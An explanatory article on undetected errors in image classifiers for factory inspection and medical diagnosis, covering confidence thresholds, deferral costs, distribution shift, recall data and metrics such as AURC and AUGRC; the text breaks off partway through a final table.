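# Detecting undetected errors in vision systems for industrial inspection and medical diagnosis

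## What is an undetected error, and how can a vision system decline to answer?

In factories, computer vision software checks camera or X-ray images of each part on a production line and reports whether the part has a defect and, if so, which type. In hospitals and clinics, similar software checks chest radiographs, skin photographs or tissue slides for signs of disease. Most of these programs are classifiers, neural networks that learn from images with known answers and then assign each new image to one of a fixed list of classes.

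Every classifier makes errors. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score to each prediction, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The system acts on high-scoring predictions and passes the rest to a person or a further test. An undetected error, which researchers also call a silent failure, is a wrong prediction with a score high enough for the system to act on it without review. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the error then passes into whatever depends on the result.

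*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option of declining to answer to C.-K. Chow, whose 1957 paper dealt with machines for recognising characters. It is now usually called selective classification.

### From image to decision

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that sorts radiographs of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach through the joint). The network receives each image as a grid of brightness values, and its layers turn that grid into a list of numbers called features, which encode textures, edges and shapes. In ViT-B/16, a widely used vision network, the list has 768 entries. For each class, a final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives four class scores, or logits.

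Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits are 5 for no anomaly, 2 for porosity, 1 for cracking and 0 for lack of penetration. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "no anomaly" is 148.4 / 159.5, or 0.93, and the other three classes share the remaining 0.07. The system predicts "no anomaly" because it has the highest probability. That probability, 0.93, is called the softmax confidence and is the standard baseline confidence score.

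In the last step, the system compares this score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, it accepts the prediction and the weld moves on. At 0.95, it defers and an inspector reads the radiograph. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a function that scores its predictions. The score can be the softmax confidence or any other number that tends to be lower for wrong predictions.

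Chow's rule gives one way to choose the threshold. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives a version in which the system should decline whenever the expected cost of its best available action exceeds the cost of declining. Di Francesco and colleagues assumed that a manual reading of one radiograph costs £350, and their failure costs work out to an average of roughly £49,000 for an unrepaired crack. With those figures, the system should refer a "no anomaly" prediction for manual reading once the chance of a hidden crack exceeds about 0.7%.

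In practice, developers often pick a round number for the threshold. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a classifier for six types of defect on steel surfaces and set the threshold at 0.90. They also deferred any image whose two highest probabilities lay within 0.10 of each other, but this rule can never defer any additional images, because a top probability of at least 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 for the second highest. The classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images. The system accepted only 33 images, all classified correctly, and deferred both errors along with 235 correct predictions. It made no undetected errors, but people would have had to check 88% of the images. The evidence is also limited, because with only 33 accepted images, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 89%.

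### The four outcomes

A prediction is right or wrong, and the system accepts or defers it. The counts below are invented, for an inspection of 1,000 welds.

| | Accepted | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 792 | 168 | 960 |
| Wrong | 8 (undetected errors) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases, here 8 of 800, or 1%. If the system had accepted every case, the error rate would have been 4%. A higher threshold usually lowers selective risk further, but it also lowers coverage. If it cut coverage to 50% and left two undetected errors, selective risk would fall to 0.4%, but inspectors would have to read 500 radiographs instead of 200.

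*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a third quantity, generalised risk, which is the number of undetected errors divided by the total number of cases, here 8 of 1,000, or 0.8%. A patient with an accepted result can use selective risk to judge how far to trust it, while a hospital or factory can use generalised risk to estimate how many undetected errors to expect across all its cases.

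These figures don't distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 welds have cracks, a prevalence of 5%, and that five of the eight undetected errors are cracked welds labeled "no anomaly". Inspectors call this an escape, the counterpart of a missed disease in medical diagnosis. Selective risk is still 1%, but the system has let through a tenth of the cracked welds. The other three errors might be sound welds labeled "cracking", which would be repaired needlessly.

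The real weld classifier had no threshold, so all of its errors were undetected in this sense. It got 15 of 246 test radiographs wrong. Nine of the 15 were escapes: it labelled two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 porous ones "no anomaly". Di Francesco and colleagues also modelled a hybrid arrangement, in which an inspector reviews every weld that the network labels as cracked or as lacking penetration. This review removes false alarms, but it cannot recover the two missed cracks, because welds labelled "no anomaly" never reach the inspector, so deferral has to apply to those predictions too.

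Research papers differ in how they label undetected errors. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, count them as false negatives, because the score missed a failure. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count them as false positives, because the score wrongly marked them as correct.

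### Ranking, calibration and familiarity

For deferral, only the order of the scores matters. An ideal score would place every wrong prediction below every right one, and a threshold between the two groups would then catch all the errors. Rabanser and Papernot use this ideal as an upper bound. With perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 96% of the time, like the one in the table, could accept 96% of cases without error. The invented weld system accepted 80% of cases, and eight of those predictions were wrong. Researchers often measure ranking by the failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

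Calibration is a different property. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with actual frequency, so that of all predictions made at 90%, 90% are right. That sounds like protection against undetected errors, but it is not:

A classifier gives each of 1,000 images a confidence score of 0.90, and 900 of its predictions are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.85, the system accepts all 1,000 predictions and makes 100 undetected errors.

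No other threshold helps, since the system can only accept every prediction or none. Scores can also be badly calibrated and still separate right predictions from wrong ones. If every right prediction scores 0.60 and every wrong one 0.59, a threshold of 0.595 catches every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration are independent requirements.

Recalibration, a common repair, therefore does little for deferral. If it stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order, the system accepts the same cases at any given coverage, as Rabanser and Papernot show. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, can reorder some cases, but the gains are small. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, such as a doctor who reads "90%" on a screen or an engineer who applies Chow's rule. An engineer who only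 wants to keep selective risk below 5% doesn't need calibration and can instead pick a threshold that achieves this on images held back from training.

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the prediction on them is wrong. It only partly overlaps with error detection. A radiograph from a new X-ray machine may look unfamiliar and still receive the right label, so deferring it wastes an inspector's time. The classifier may also miss a hairline crack in an ordinary radiograph, an error that out-of-distribution detection is not designed to flag.

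Low confidence does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar image either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that a classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Measuring distance from the training images can also fail. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A standard distance measure on the network's features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

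In medical imaging, too, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) found in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that improving calibration or the handling of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve the detection of errors on familiar ones. A system may well need separate checks for unfamiliar inputs and for likely errors. TRUECAM, which identifies cancer subtypes from digitised tissue slides, has both. It detects inputs outside its scope and defers difficult cases to pathologists, according to LabMedica's *Uncertainty Aware AI Tool Improves Digital Pathology for Cancer Subtyping*.

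### When images in use differ from the training images

Vision systems make errors even on images much like those in training, because some images are ambiguous and no network learns perfectly. Distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, causes more errors. It can also make the score less reliable for ranking cases. Rabanser and Papernot found that as shift grew stronger, accuracy among accepted cases fell further below the maximum that perfect ranking would allow. Bungert and colleagues sort the shifts that affect medical images into three groups, which also apply to industrial inspection.

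Corruption shift is damage to the image itself, such as blur, noise or bad exposure. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya artificially degraded their steel images, accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% under mild corruption and to below 40% under stronger corruption. Bungert and colleagues found that brightening a skin photograph could cause an undetected error by making a malignant lesion look smoother and paler, like a benign one.

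A new scanner, camera or site causes acquisition shift. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest radiographs from one American hospital and tested it at another. The share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it found dropped from 0.424 to 0.008, or one radiograph in 121. Radiographs with oedema still tended to score higher than those without, but the fixed cut-off above which the network reports a finding no longer worked. A deferral threshold is also fixed and can fail in the same way. In a factory, the cause may be hard to spot. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) warns that a new exposure setting or a hidden resizing step changes the model's input even when the application code stays the same. Lighting, viewpoint and the position of the part also matter. *SPARC* (2026),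 a paper on recalibrating defect detectors for each incoming lot, cites recent benchmarks in which changes of light or viewpoint substantially degraded strong detectors.

Manifestation shift occurs when a known disease or defect appears in a new variety. Bungert and colleagues trained a network without certain types of skin lesion. The benign lesions among those types had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data, and the network misclassified some of them with high confidence. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a similar problem in the inspection of used parts, where surface irregularities on a slightly worn but acceptable casting resembled defects in the training data.

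Sometimes a new kind of input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), for example, reports that the categories of solar panel defects keep changing. The softmax probabilities still add up to 1 over the old classes, so a classifier without the right class must give a wrong answer. Each wrong answer that the system accepts is an undetected error.

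The mix of cases can change while the individual images look the same. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Likewise, a bad batch of welding wire could suddenly make cracks more common.

When new images differ from the training images, they tend to differ in several ways at once. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a classifier that recognised every case of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in its own test images but none of the 457 cases in outside images. The training images mostly showed advanced disease, and the outside images also had a different colour cast. Correcting the colours restored only part of the performance.

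### Fewer errors or better warnings

Developers can reduce undetected errors in two ways. They can build a classifier that makes fewer errors, for example by training it on more varied images, or they can find a confidence score that catches more of the errors that remain. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the two should be assessed together, because many scoring methods change how the classifier trains and therefore which errors it makes.

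A system that catches a larger share of its errors can still let more of them through. Suppose systems A and B each accept 800 of 1,000 welds. A makes 20 errors and defers 10 of them, while B makes 60 and defers 45. B catches 75% of its errors, compared with 50% for A, but it lets 15 through, compared with 10 for A. Ranking measures such as the failure AUROC can mislead in the same way, since a method that damages the classifier may raise the AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. Accuracy alone is also misleading, because a classifier with fewer errors can still leave more of them undetected if those few all carry high scores. Summary measures such as the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) are meant to combine accuracy and error detection in one number.

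## Why can one confident wrong answer do so much harm?

Error rates don't measure how much damage each error does. If the system defers a wrong prediction to a person, that person may correct it, but if the system accepts the prediction, the factory ships the part or the clinic sends the patient home, often without a second look. A crack or tumour can then grow for years before anyone notices, and by then the original image may be hard to connect with the harm. The error also tends to repeat, because every copy of a model has the same learned weights. If one copy misses a flaw, the copies on other production lines or in other hospitals will probably miss it too.

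### Two cracked fan blades

In two well-documented cases from aircraft maintenance, a human inspector passed a defective part. The hollow titanium fan blades of some Pratt & Whitney engines can crack from the inside. To find the cracks, the company vibrates each blade with sound, which makes the two faces of a crack rub together and heat up. A thermal camera records the warm spot, a computer processes the images, and an inspector decides what each spot means.

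In February 2018, a blade broke on a United Airlines Boeing 777 bound for Honolulu. The plane landed safely, and none of the 378 people on board were hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), inspection images from 2010 showed a small warm spot where the crack began, and images from 2015 showed a larger one. Both times, inspectors blamed the paint used in the test and passed the blade. The two inspectors had about 40 hours of on-the-job training. The one who passed the blade in 2015 said he never found out whether the blades he rejected were cracked.

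Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its records for all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected, but another cracked blade stayed in service. It broke in February 2021, minutes after a United flight left Denver. The engine caught fire, and debris fell on a public park and residential areas, again without injuries. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, in 2016 software had flagged two faint spots near where the crack began. The inspector dismissed them as "extraneous", probably camera noise or loose grit. The rules called for a second scan or a team review, but investigators found no record of either, and reviewers accepted the inspector's reading after the 2018 accident. Manufacturing flaws had also weakened the blade, and the NTSB listed the inadequate inspection as a contributing factor.

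The Denver case shows how long an accepted error can stay hidden, and that a second look may repeat the first mistake. It isn't an argument against automatic inspection, because the software flagged the spots.

### Ten escapes in a million parts

Defects and diseases are usually rare, so undetected errors are hard to see in overall figures. Suppose a factory makes 1,000,000 parts, of which 0.1% are defective. Its inspection system catches 99% of the defects and wrongly flags 1% of the good parts. People review every flagged part, and the factory ships the rest. Now suppose a screening programme examines 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease. Its system catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. The table works out both examples.

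| | Factory | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| With the defect or disease | 1,000 | 500 |
| Caught | 990 | 450 |
| Missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 4,975 |
| Accepted as clear | 989,020 | 94,575 |
| Missed per million accepted | 10 | 529 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 95.0% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A system that passed every part without looking at it would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the real system, but it would let through 1,000 defects instead of 10. Selective risk can also be falsely reassuring. In the screening programme, an "all clear" is right more than 99.9% of the time, mainly because almost everyone screened is healthy, yet the system misses one in ten people who have the disease.

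The risk that an "all clear" is wrong also depends on prevalence. If a clinic used the same screening system on patients with symptoms, 20% of whom had the disease, about 2.6% of its accepted results would be wrong. That is nearly 50 times the rate in the screening programme, even though the system detects the same share of cases and raises false alarms at the same rate.

Spot checks are unlikely to find the defective parts the factory has accepted. An inspector who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted parts would have a 99% chance of finding no defective ones, which is one reason very low error rates are hard to prove.

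### When is a review worth its cost?

Chow's rule compares the expected cost of accepting a prediction with the cost of reviewing it. Suppose that a prediction has probability q of being wrong, that an error costs E and that a review costs R and always finds the right answer. Accepting the prediction costs q × E on average, and deferring it costs R. The system should therefore accept only if

q × E < R, or q < R / E.

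The 0.7% limit in the weld example comes from this formula. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the limit is 0.1%, so the system needs more than 99.9% confidence to pass a case.

Suppose each review costs the factory 1 unit and each escape costs 1,000 units. Without the system, shipping everything would cost 1,000,000 units for 1,000 escapes, and reviewing all 1,000,000 parts would cost the same. With the system, the factory pays 10,980 units to review the flagged parts and 10,000 units for the ten escapes. The total is about 98% lower, but those ten parts in a million account for almost half of it.

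The rule only works if the confidence score is a true probability, at least near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for two classes in its analysis of Chow's rule. If the penalty for a review is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the system should accept any prediction with more than 80% confidence. It should accept the prediction whether the true figure is 88% or 96%, so the score only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold.

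It is hard even to establish that scores of 99.9% are accurate. Suppose predictions with that score are right only 99% of the time. Accepting one then costs, on average, ten times as much as reviewing it, but a small test would probably not reveal the problem. The steel classifier described earlier had 270 test images. If all of them had scored 99.9%, the expected number of errors would be 0.3 if the scores were accurate and 2.7 if the true figure was 99%. Even in the second case, the test would have about a 7% chance of showing no errors. Normally far fewer images score that high, and fewer still contain the rare defects that matter most.

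For this reason, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, advises against Chow's rule when the scores are only estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative in which developers measure how many missed defects and false alarms each threshold produces, then choose the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. This avoids treating the scores as exact probabilities, and it has worked better than Chow's rule on real data. The method still requires enough images of known defects to measure the misses.

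### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

Two thresholds are useful because a miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that a part is defective, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of scrapping a good part. The factory has three options:

- Passing the part costs p × M on average.
- Scrapping it costs (1 − p) × F on average.
- Reviewing it costs R.

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 20 and a miss 1,000. Passing a part is cheapest when p, the probability that it is defective, is below 0.1%. Scrapping it is cheapest when p is above 95%, and an inspector should review everything in between. The system therefore needs 99.9% confidence to act on "no defect" but only 95% to act on "defect". A single threshold for both predictions would either let through too many defects or send too many obvious ones for review. For a cheap screw, scrapping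 a good part may cost less than inspecting it. In that case, the factory should skip review and scrap any part that looks suspicious enough.

These calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If inspectors miss 20% of the defects sent to them, each review is worth less, so the limit for passing a part rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

In *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) weighted each type of error separately in a test on real inspection images. They gave vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, 2,021 drone close-ups of power-line equipment. The models could answer "normal", "defect" or "cannot judge". Without special training, the small model InternVL3.5-2B missed none of the 766 defects, but it raised false alarms on 70% of the normal items and declined to judge 20% of the defective ones. The larger InternVL3.5-8B raised almost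 no false alarms but missed 63% of the defects.

Which model costs less depends on how common defects are. Defects made up 37.9% of the test images. At that rate, if a review costs the same as a false alarm, the small model is cheaper once a miss costs more than 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% of items are defective, a miss has to cost about 148 times as much for the small model to be cheaper, because false alarms on normal items make up most of the total cost. A factory that chose a model using a test set with far more defects than its production line could easily pick the more expensive one.

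After training on power-line images, three models, including these two, missed between 5% and 10% of the defects. The small model had missed none before training, but its false alarms fell to below 1% of the normal items. The models also stopped declining to answer, because "cannot judge" was never the right answer in the training data. They answered "normal" for every defect they missed, so nothing in those answers would have prompted a review.

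### Cost-based abstention in a 2026 defect study

In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) trained a classifier that can abstain by choosing an extra output for "no decision". A setting called the payoff controls how much the classifier gains from committing to the right class instead of abstaining. They proved that it is best to always abstain when the payoff is below 1 and never abstain when it is above the number of classes, so useful values lie in between.

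None of their data were images. The first dataset contained simulated readings from circuit-board soldering, such as humidity and peak temperature, and the task was to recognise two kinds of solder defect. When the classifier abstained on just under 10% of cases, accuracy on the rest rose from 95.10% to 98.17%. On a harder version, where the classes overlapped more, accuracy rose only from 87.59% to 89.94%.

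The second dataset consisted of 266,170 written reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about problems with medical devices. The classifier sorted them into malfunction, basic injury, serious injury and death. At a target coverage of 90%, accuracy rose from 94.68% to 97.23%. That means about 25 undetected errors per 1,000 reports instead of 53. Some of the gain may not carry over to new reports, because near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test data.

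The study supports the idea that a classifier can learn when to abstain, but it is weak evidence about inspection images, which pose problems such as new lighting and unfamiliar defects. The training method also penalizes all errors equally, so mistaking a death for a malfunction counts no more than the reverse. Of the accepted predictions, 2.77% were still wrong, almost 28 times the 0.1% limit in the example above.

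### Recalls and incident reports for medical AI

Official records show that AI medical devices produce wrong results, but they rarely establish that the AI harmed a patient. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and those recalls covered 935,063 units, so a single fault can reach many users. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

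Most AI medical devices are for radiology, and so are most of the recalled ones. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that 43 had been recalled, 30 of them in radiology. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, and only 2.1% of software-only devices were recalled, compared with 12.1% of the combined ones. Some recalls may therefore have had nothing to do with a wrong prediction. Neither study counted injured patients or checked whether the errors had high confidence scores.

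Reports of individual incidents give more detail but are just as hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports filed with the FDA between 2010 and 2023. Most concerned two products that do not read medical scans, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and the families did not link either death to the device.

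In one of the cases, a patient received a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The company investigated and traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

More recent reports also do not establish the cause. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described allegations that an ultrasound device misidentified fetal body parts and that a heart monitor missed abnormal heartbeats. The ultrasound report, from June 2025, stated that no patient was harmed, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). The same article counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021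 and October 2025 and noted the FDA's warning that blame cannot be assigned from such reports alone. Integra LifeSciences, which owns a surgical navigation system named in several reports, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any alleged injury.

The lack of proven cases doesn't mean that undetected errors are harmless, because the reporting system probably misses many of them. People can report only the errors they discover, and Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) found that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Some faults are also invisible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. No individual result proves a malfunction, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of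 none. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the patients' diagnoses.

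## How is an error detector scored?

To score an error detector, researchers run the classifier on test images with known answers and sort its predictions from most to least confident. Ideally, every error would be at the bottom of the list. Several measures summarize how close the list comes to this order, and the choice of measure can change which of two detectors ranks higher.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two of them wrong. The table compares three confidence scores that rank the two errors differently among the ten predictions. Higher is better for failure AUROC, and lower is better for every other measure.

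| | Errors 9th and 10th | Errors 1st and 10th | Errors 5th and 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Excess AURC | 0 | 0.272 | 0.118 |
| AUGRC | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

### What the measures count

The failure AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one right prediction, in which the right prediction scores higher. Here, two wrong and eight right predictions make 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The error at the top of the list scores higher than all eight right predictions, and the error at the bottom scores lower than all eight. The right prediction therefore scores higher in 8 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

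Failure AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour diagnosis, notes that it can also look too good when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 predictions are wrong and the failure AUROC is 0.95. On average, about 500 correct predictions then score lower than each error, so reviewers who start with the lowest scores must check hundreds of correct predictions to catch a typical error. The glioma study therefore adds average precision, which drops when many correct predictions rank ahead of the errors.

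The false positive rate at 95% detection is measured at a single threshold, and its meaning depends on whether a paper counts right predictions or errors as "positives". Jaeger and colleagues count right predictions, so the threshold is the one at which the system accepts 95% of the right predictions, and the measure is the share of wrong predictions it also accepts. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, counts errors. Under that convention, the threshold would be the one at which the system catches 95% of the errors, and the measure would be the share of right predictions it also defers. For the list with errors 1st and 10th, the figure would be 100% instead of 50%, because the system would have to defer everything to catch the error at the top.

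Selective risk at a fixed coverage is the easiest figure to use in practice. *ShiftGuard* reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. The choice of coverage can determine which score performs better. At 80% coverage, the list with errors 5th and 6th contains two undetected errors, and the list with errors 1st and 10th contains one. At 40% coverage, the list with errors 5th and 6th contains none, and the other still contains one. Developers should therefore choose the coverage before they see the results.

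The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) avoids this choice by averaging selective risk over all coverages. In the example, the system first accepts only the top prediction, then the top two, and so on. When the two errors rank 9th and 10th, selective risk is 0 for the first eight steps, then 1/9, then 2/10, and the average is 0.031. If one error moves to 1st place, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, then 2/10. The average is then 0.303, almost ten times as high.

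Excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have, here 0.031. It is meant to measure only the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite several papers showing that the classifier's accuracy still affects it. For example, when scores are assigned at random on a large test set, excess AURC is about 0.049 if the classifier is 95% accurate and 0.179 if it is 80% accurate, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

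Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which averages generalised risk instead. At each step, this risk is the number of undetected errors divided by all ten cases, not just the accepted ones. If the errors rank 9th and 10th, the risk is 0 for eight steps, then 0.1 and 0.2, and the average is 0.03. If they rank 1st and 10th, the risk is 0.1 for nine steps and then 0.2, and the average is 0.11.

They also showed that AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and the failure AUROC:

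AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

This is the chance that a randomly drawn case is wrong and scores higher than a second randomly drawn case. The first term covers draws in which the second case is right, and the second term covers draws in which both are wrong. For an accuracy of 0.95 and a failure AUROC of 0.85, the formula gives

0.15 × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.05² ≈ 0.0084.

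Averaged over all coverages, the system therefore makes about 8.4 undetected errors per 1,000 cases. Random scores would give 25, and a perfect ranking would give 1.25. Raising the failure AUROC to 0.90 would reduce the figure to 6.0, while raising accuracy to 0.97 instead would reduce it to 4.8. AUGRC thus measures improvements in accuracy and in error detection on the same scale.

For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.02 and 0.10, not 0.03 and 0.11. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) explains that averaging over steps gives a higher value than drawing straight lines between them. The difference is the error rate divided by twice the number of cases, here 0.2 / 20 = 0.01. It almost vanishes on large test sets, but the paper warns that it can change which of two models scores better. AURC has similar problems. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the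 Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimates of AURC from limited samples are generally biased.

### Should a very confident error count for more?

The two lists in the last two columns of the table have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, so their AUGRC is the same, but AURC is twice as high for the list with an error in 1st place.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by proving that AURC is an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all cases that score no higher than the error. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the list and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%, and it keeps growing without limit towards the top. In AUGRC, the weight is G, so an error at the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle.

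Traub and colleagues argue that AURC puts far too much weight on the most confident errors. They set out five requirements for a summary measure:

- It should reflect both accuracy and ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge a ranking by how far it is from the ideal order.
- It should work with any confidence score.
- It should work with any way of measuring errors, not just right or wrong.

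By their analysis, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. The ten predictions show how AURC fails the second. Moving the errors from 1st and 10th to 4th and 6th worsens the failure AUROC from 0.50 to 0.44 but improves AURC from 0.303 to 0.174.

To see whether this matters on real images, the researchers compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, one of which contains tissue images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance differences between test images are an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors below its correct predictions, but had a worse AURC. AURC penalised it mainly for a handful of its 446 errors, which had very high confidence and came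 from images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

The opposite view is that a very confident error deserves extra weight because the system defers less confident predictions first, so no practical threshold will catch it. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) chose excess AURC over AUGRC for this reason. Its classifiers screen Android apps, not images, and the choice made little difference there because the two measures ranked the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). Jaeger and colleagues had also recommended AURC in 2022, although three of the four later worked on the paper that criticises it.

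In a safety-critical system, there is less reason than it seems to give very confident errors extra weight. A cracked weld that the system accepts does the same damage whether its score was 0.96 or 0.9999. Very confident errors matter more only if the operator plans to accept a small share of cases or may later need to raise the threshold. A factory that accepts 80% of its parts would be better off with errors ranked 1st and 10th by confidence than with errors ranked 5th and 6th, but AURC gives the second ranking a better score. However, the second requirement is partly circular. Traub and colleagues measure ranking by the failure AUROC, which counts every misordered pair equally, so any measure that gives confident errors extra weight is bound to fail the requirement.

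AUGRC is therefore the better default for comparing methods, but a factory or hospital also needs the selective risk at the coverage it plans to use. If it will only work within a certain range of coverage, it can compute AUGRC over that range alone, as Traub and colleagues suggest. Someone should also look at the most confident errors individually. Some will be labelling mistakes, and the rest are faults that a higher threshold is unlikely to fix.

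In their usual form, both measures count a missed tumour the same as a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that AURC and excess AURC stay the same if a minor error and a serious one swap places in the list. The proof covers any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong predictions, which includes AUGRC when it counts every error as 1. AUGRC also allows errors of different sizes, so developers can avoid this problem by weighting each type of error by its severity.

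### High accuracy and missed disease

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. The researchers trained five networks to distinguish diseased from normal tissue in endoscopy images of the digestive tract and averaged their outputs. The training and validation images all had the same resolution, and the 5,909 test images had other resolutions, to imitate a change of equipment. Accuracy was 0.683 on all the test images, but rose to 0.852 when the system accepted only the 25% it was most certain about.

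Most of that gain came from healthy tissue. Among the accepted images, specificity, the share of healthy cases that the system clears, was 0.985. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it finds, was only 0.611. These figures imply the following counts for the 1,477 accepted images:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called diseased | 321 | 14 | 335 |
| Called normal | 204 | 938 | 1,142 |
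| Total | 525 | 952 | 1,477 |

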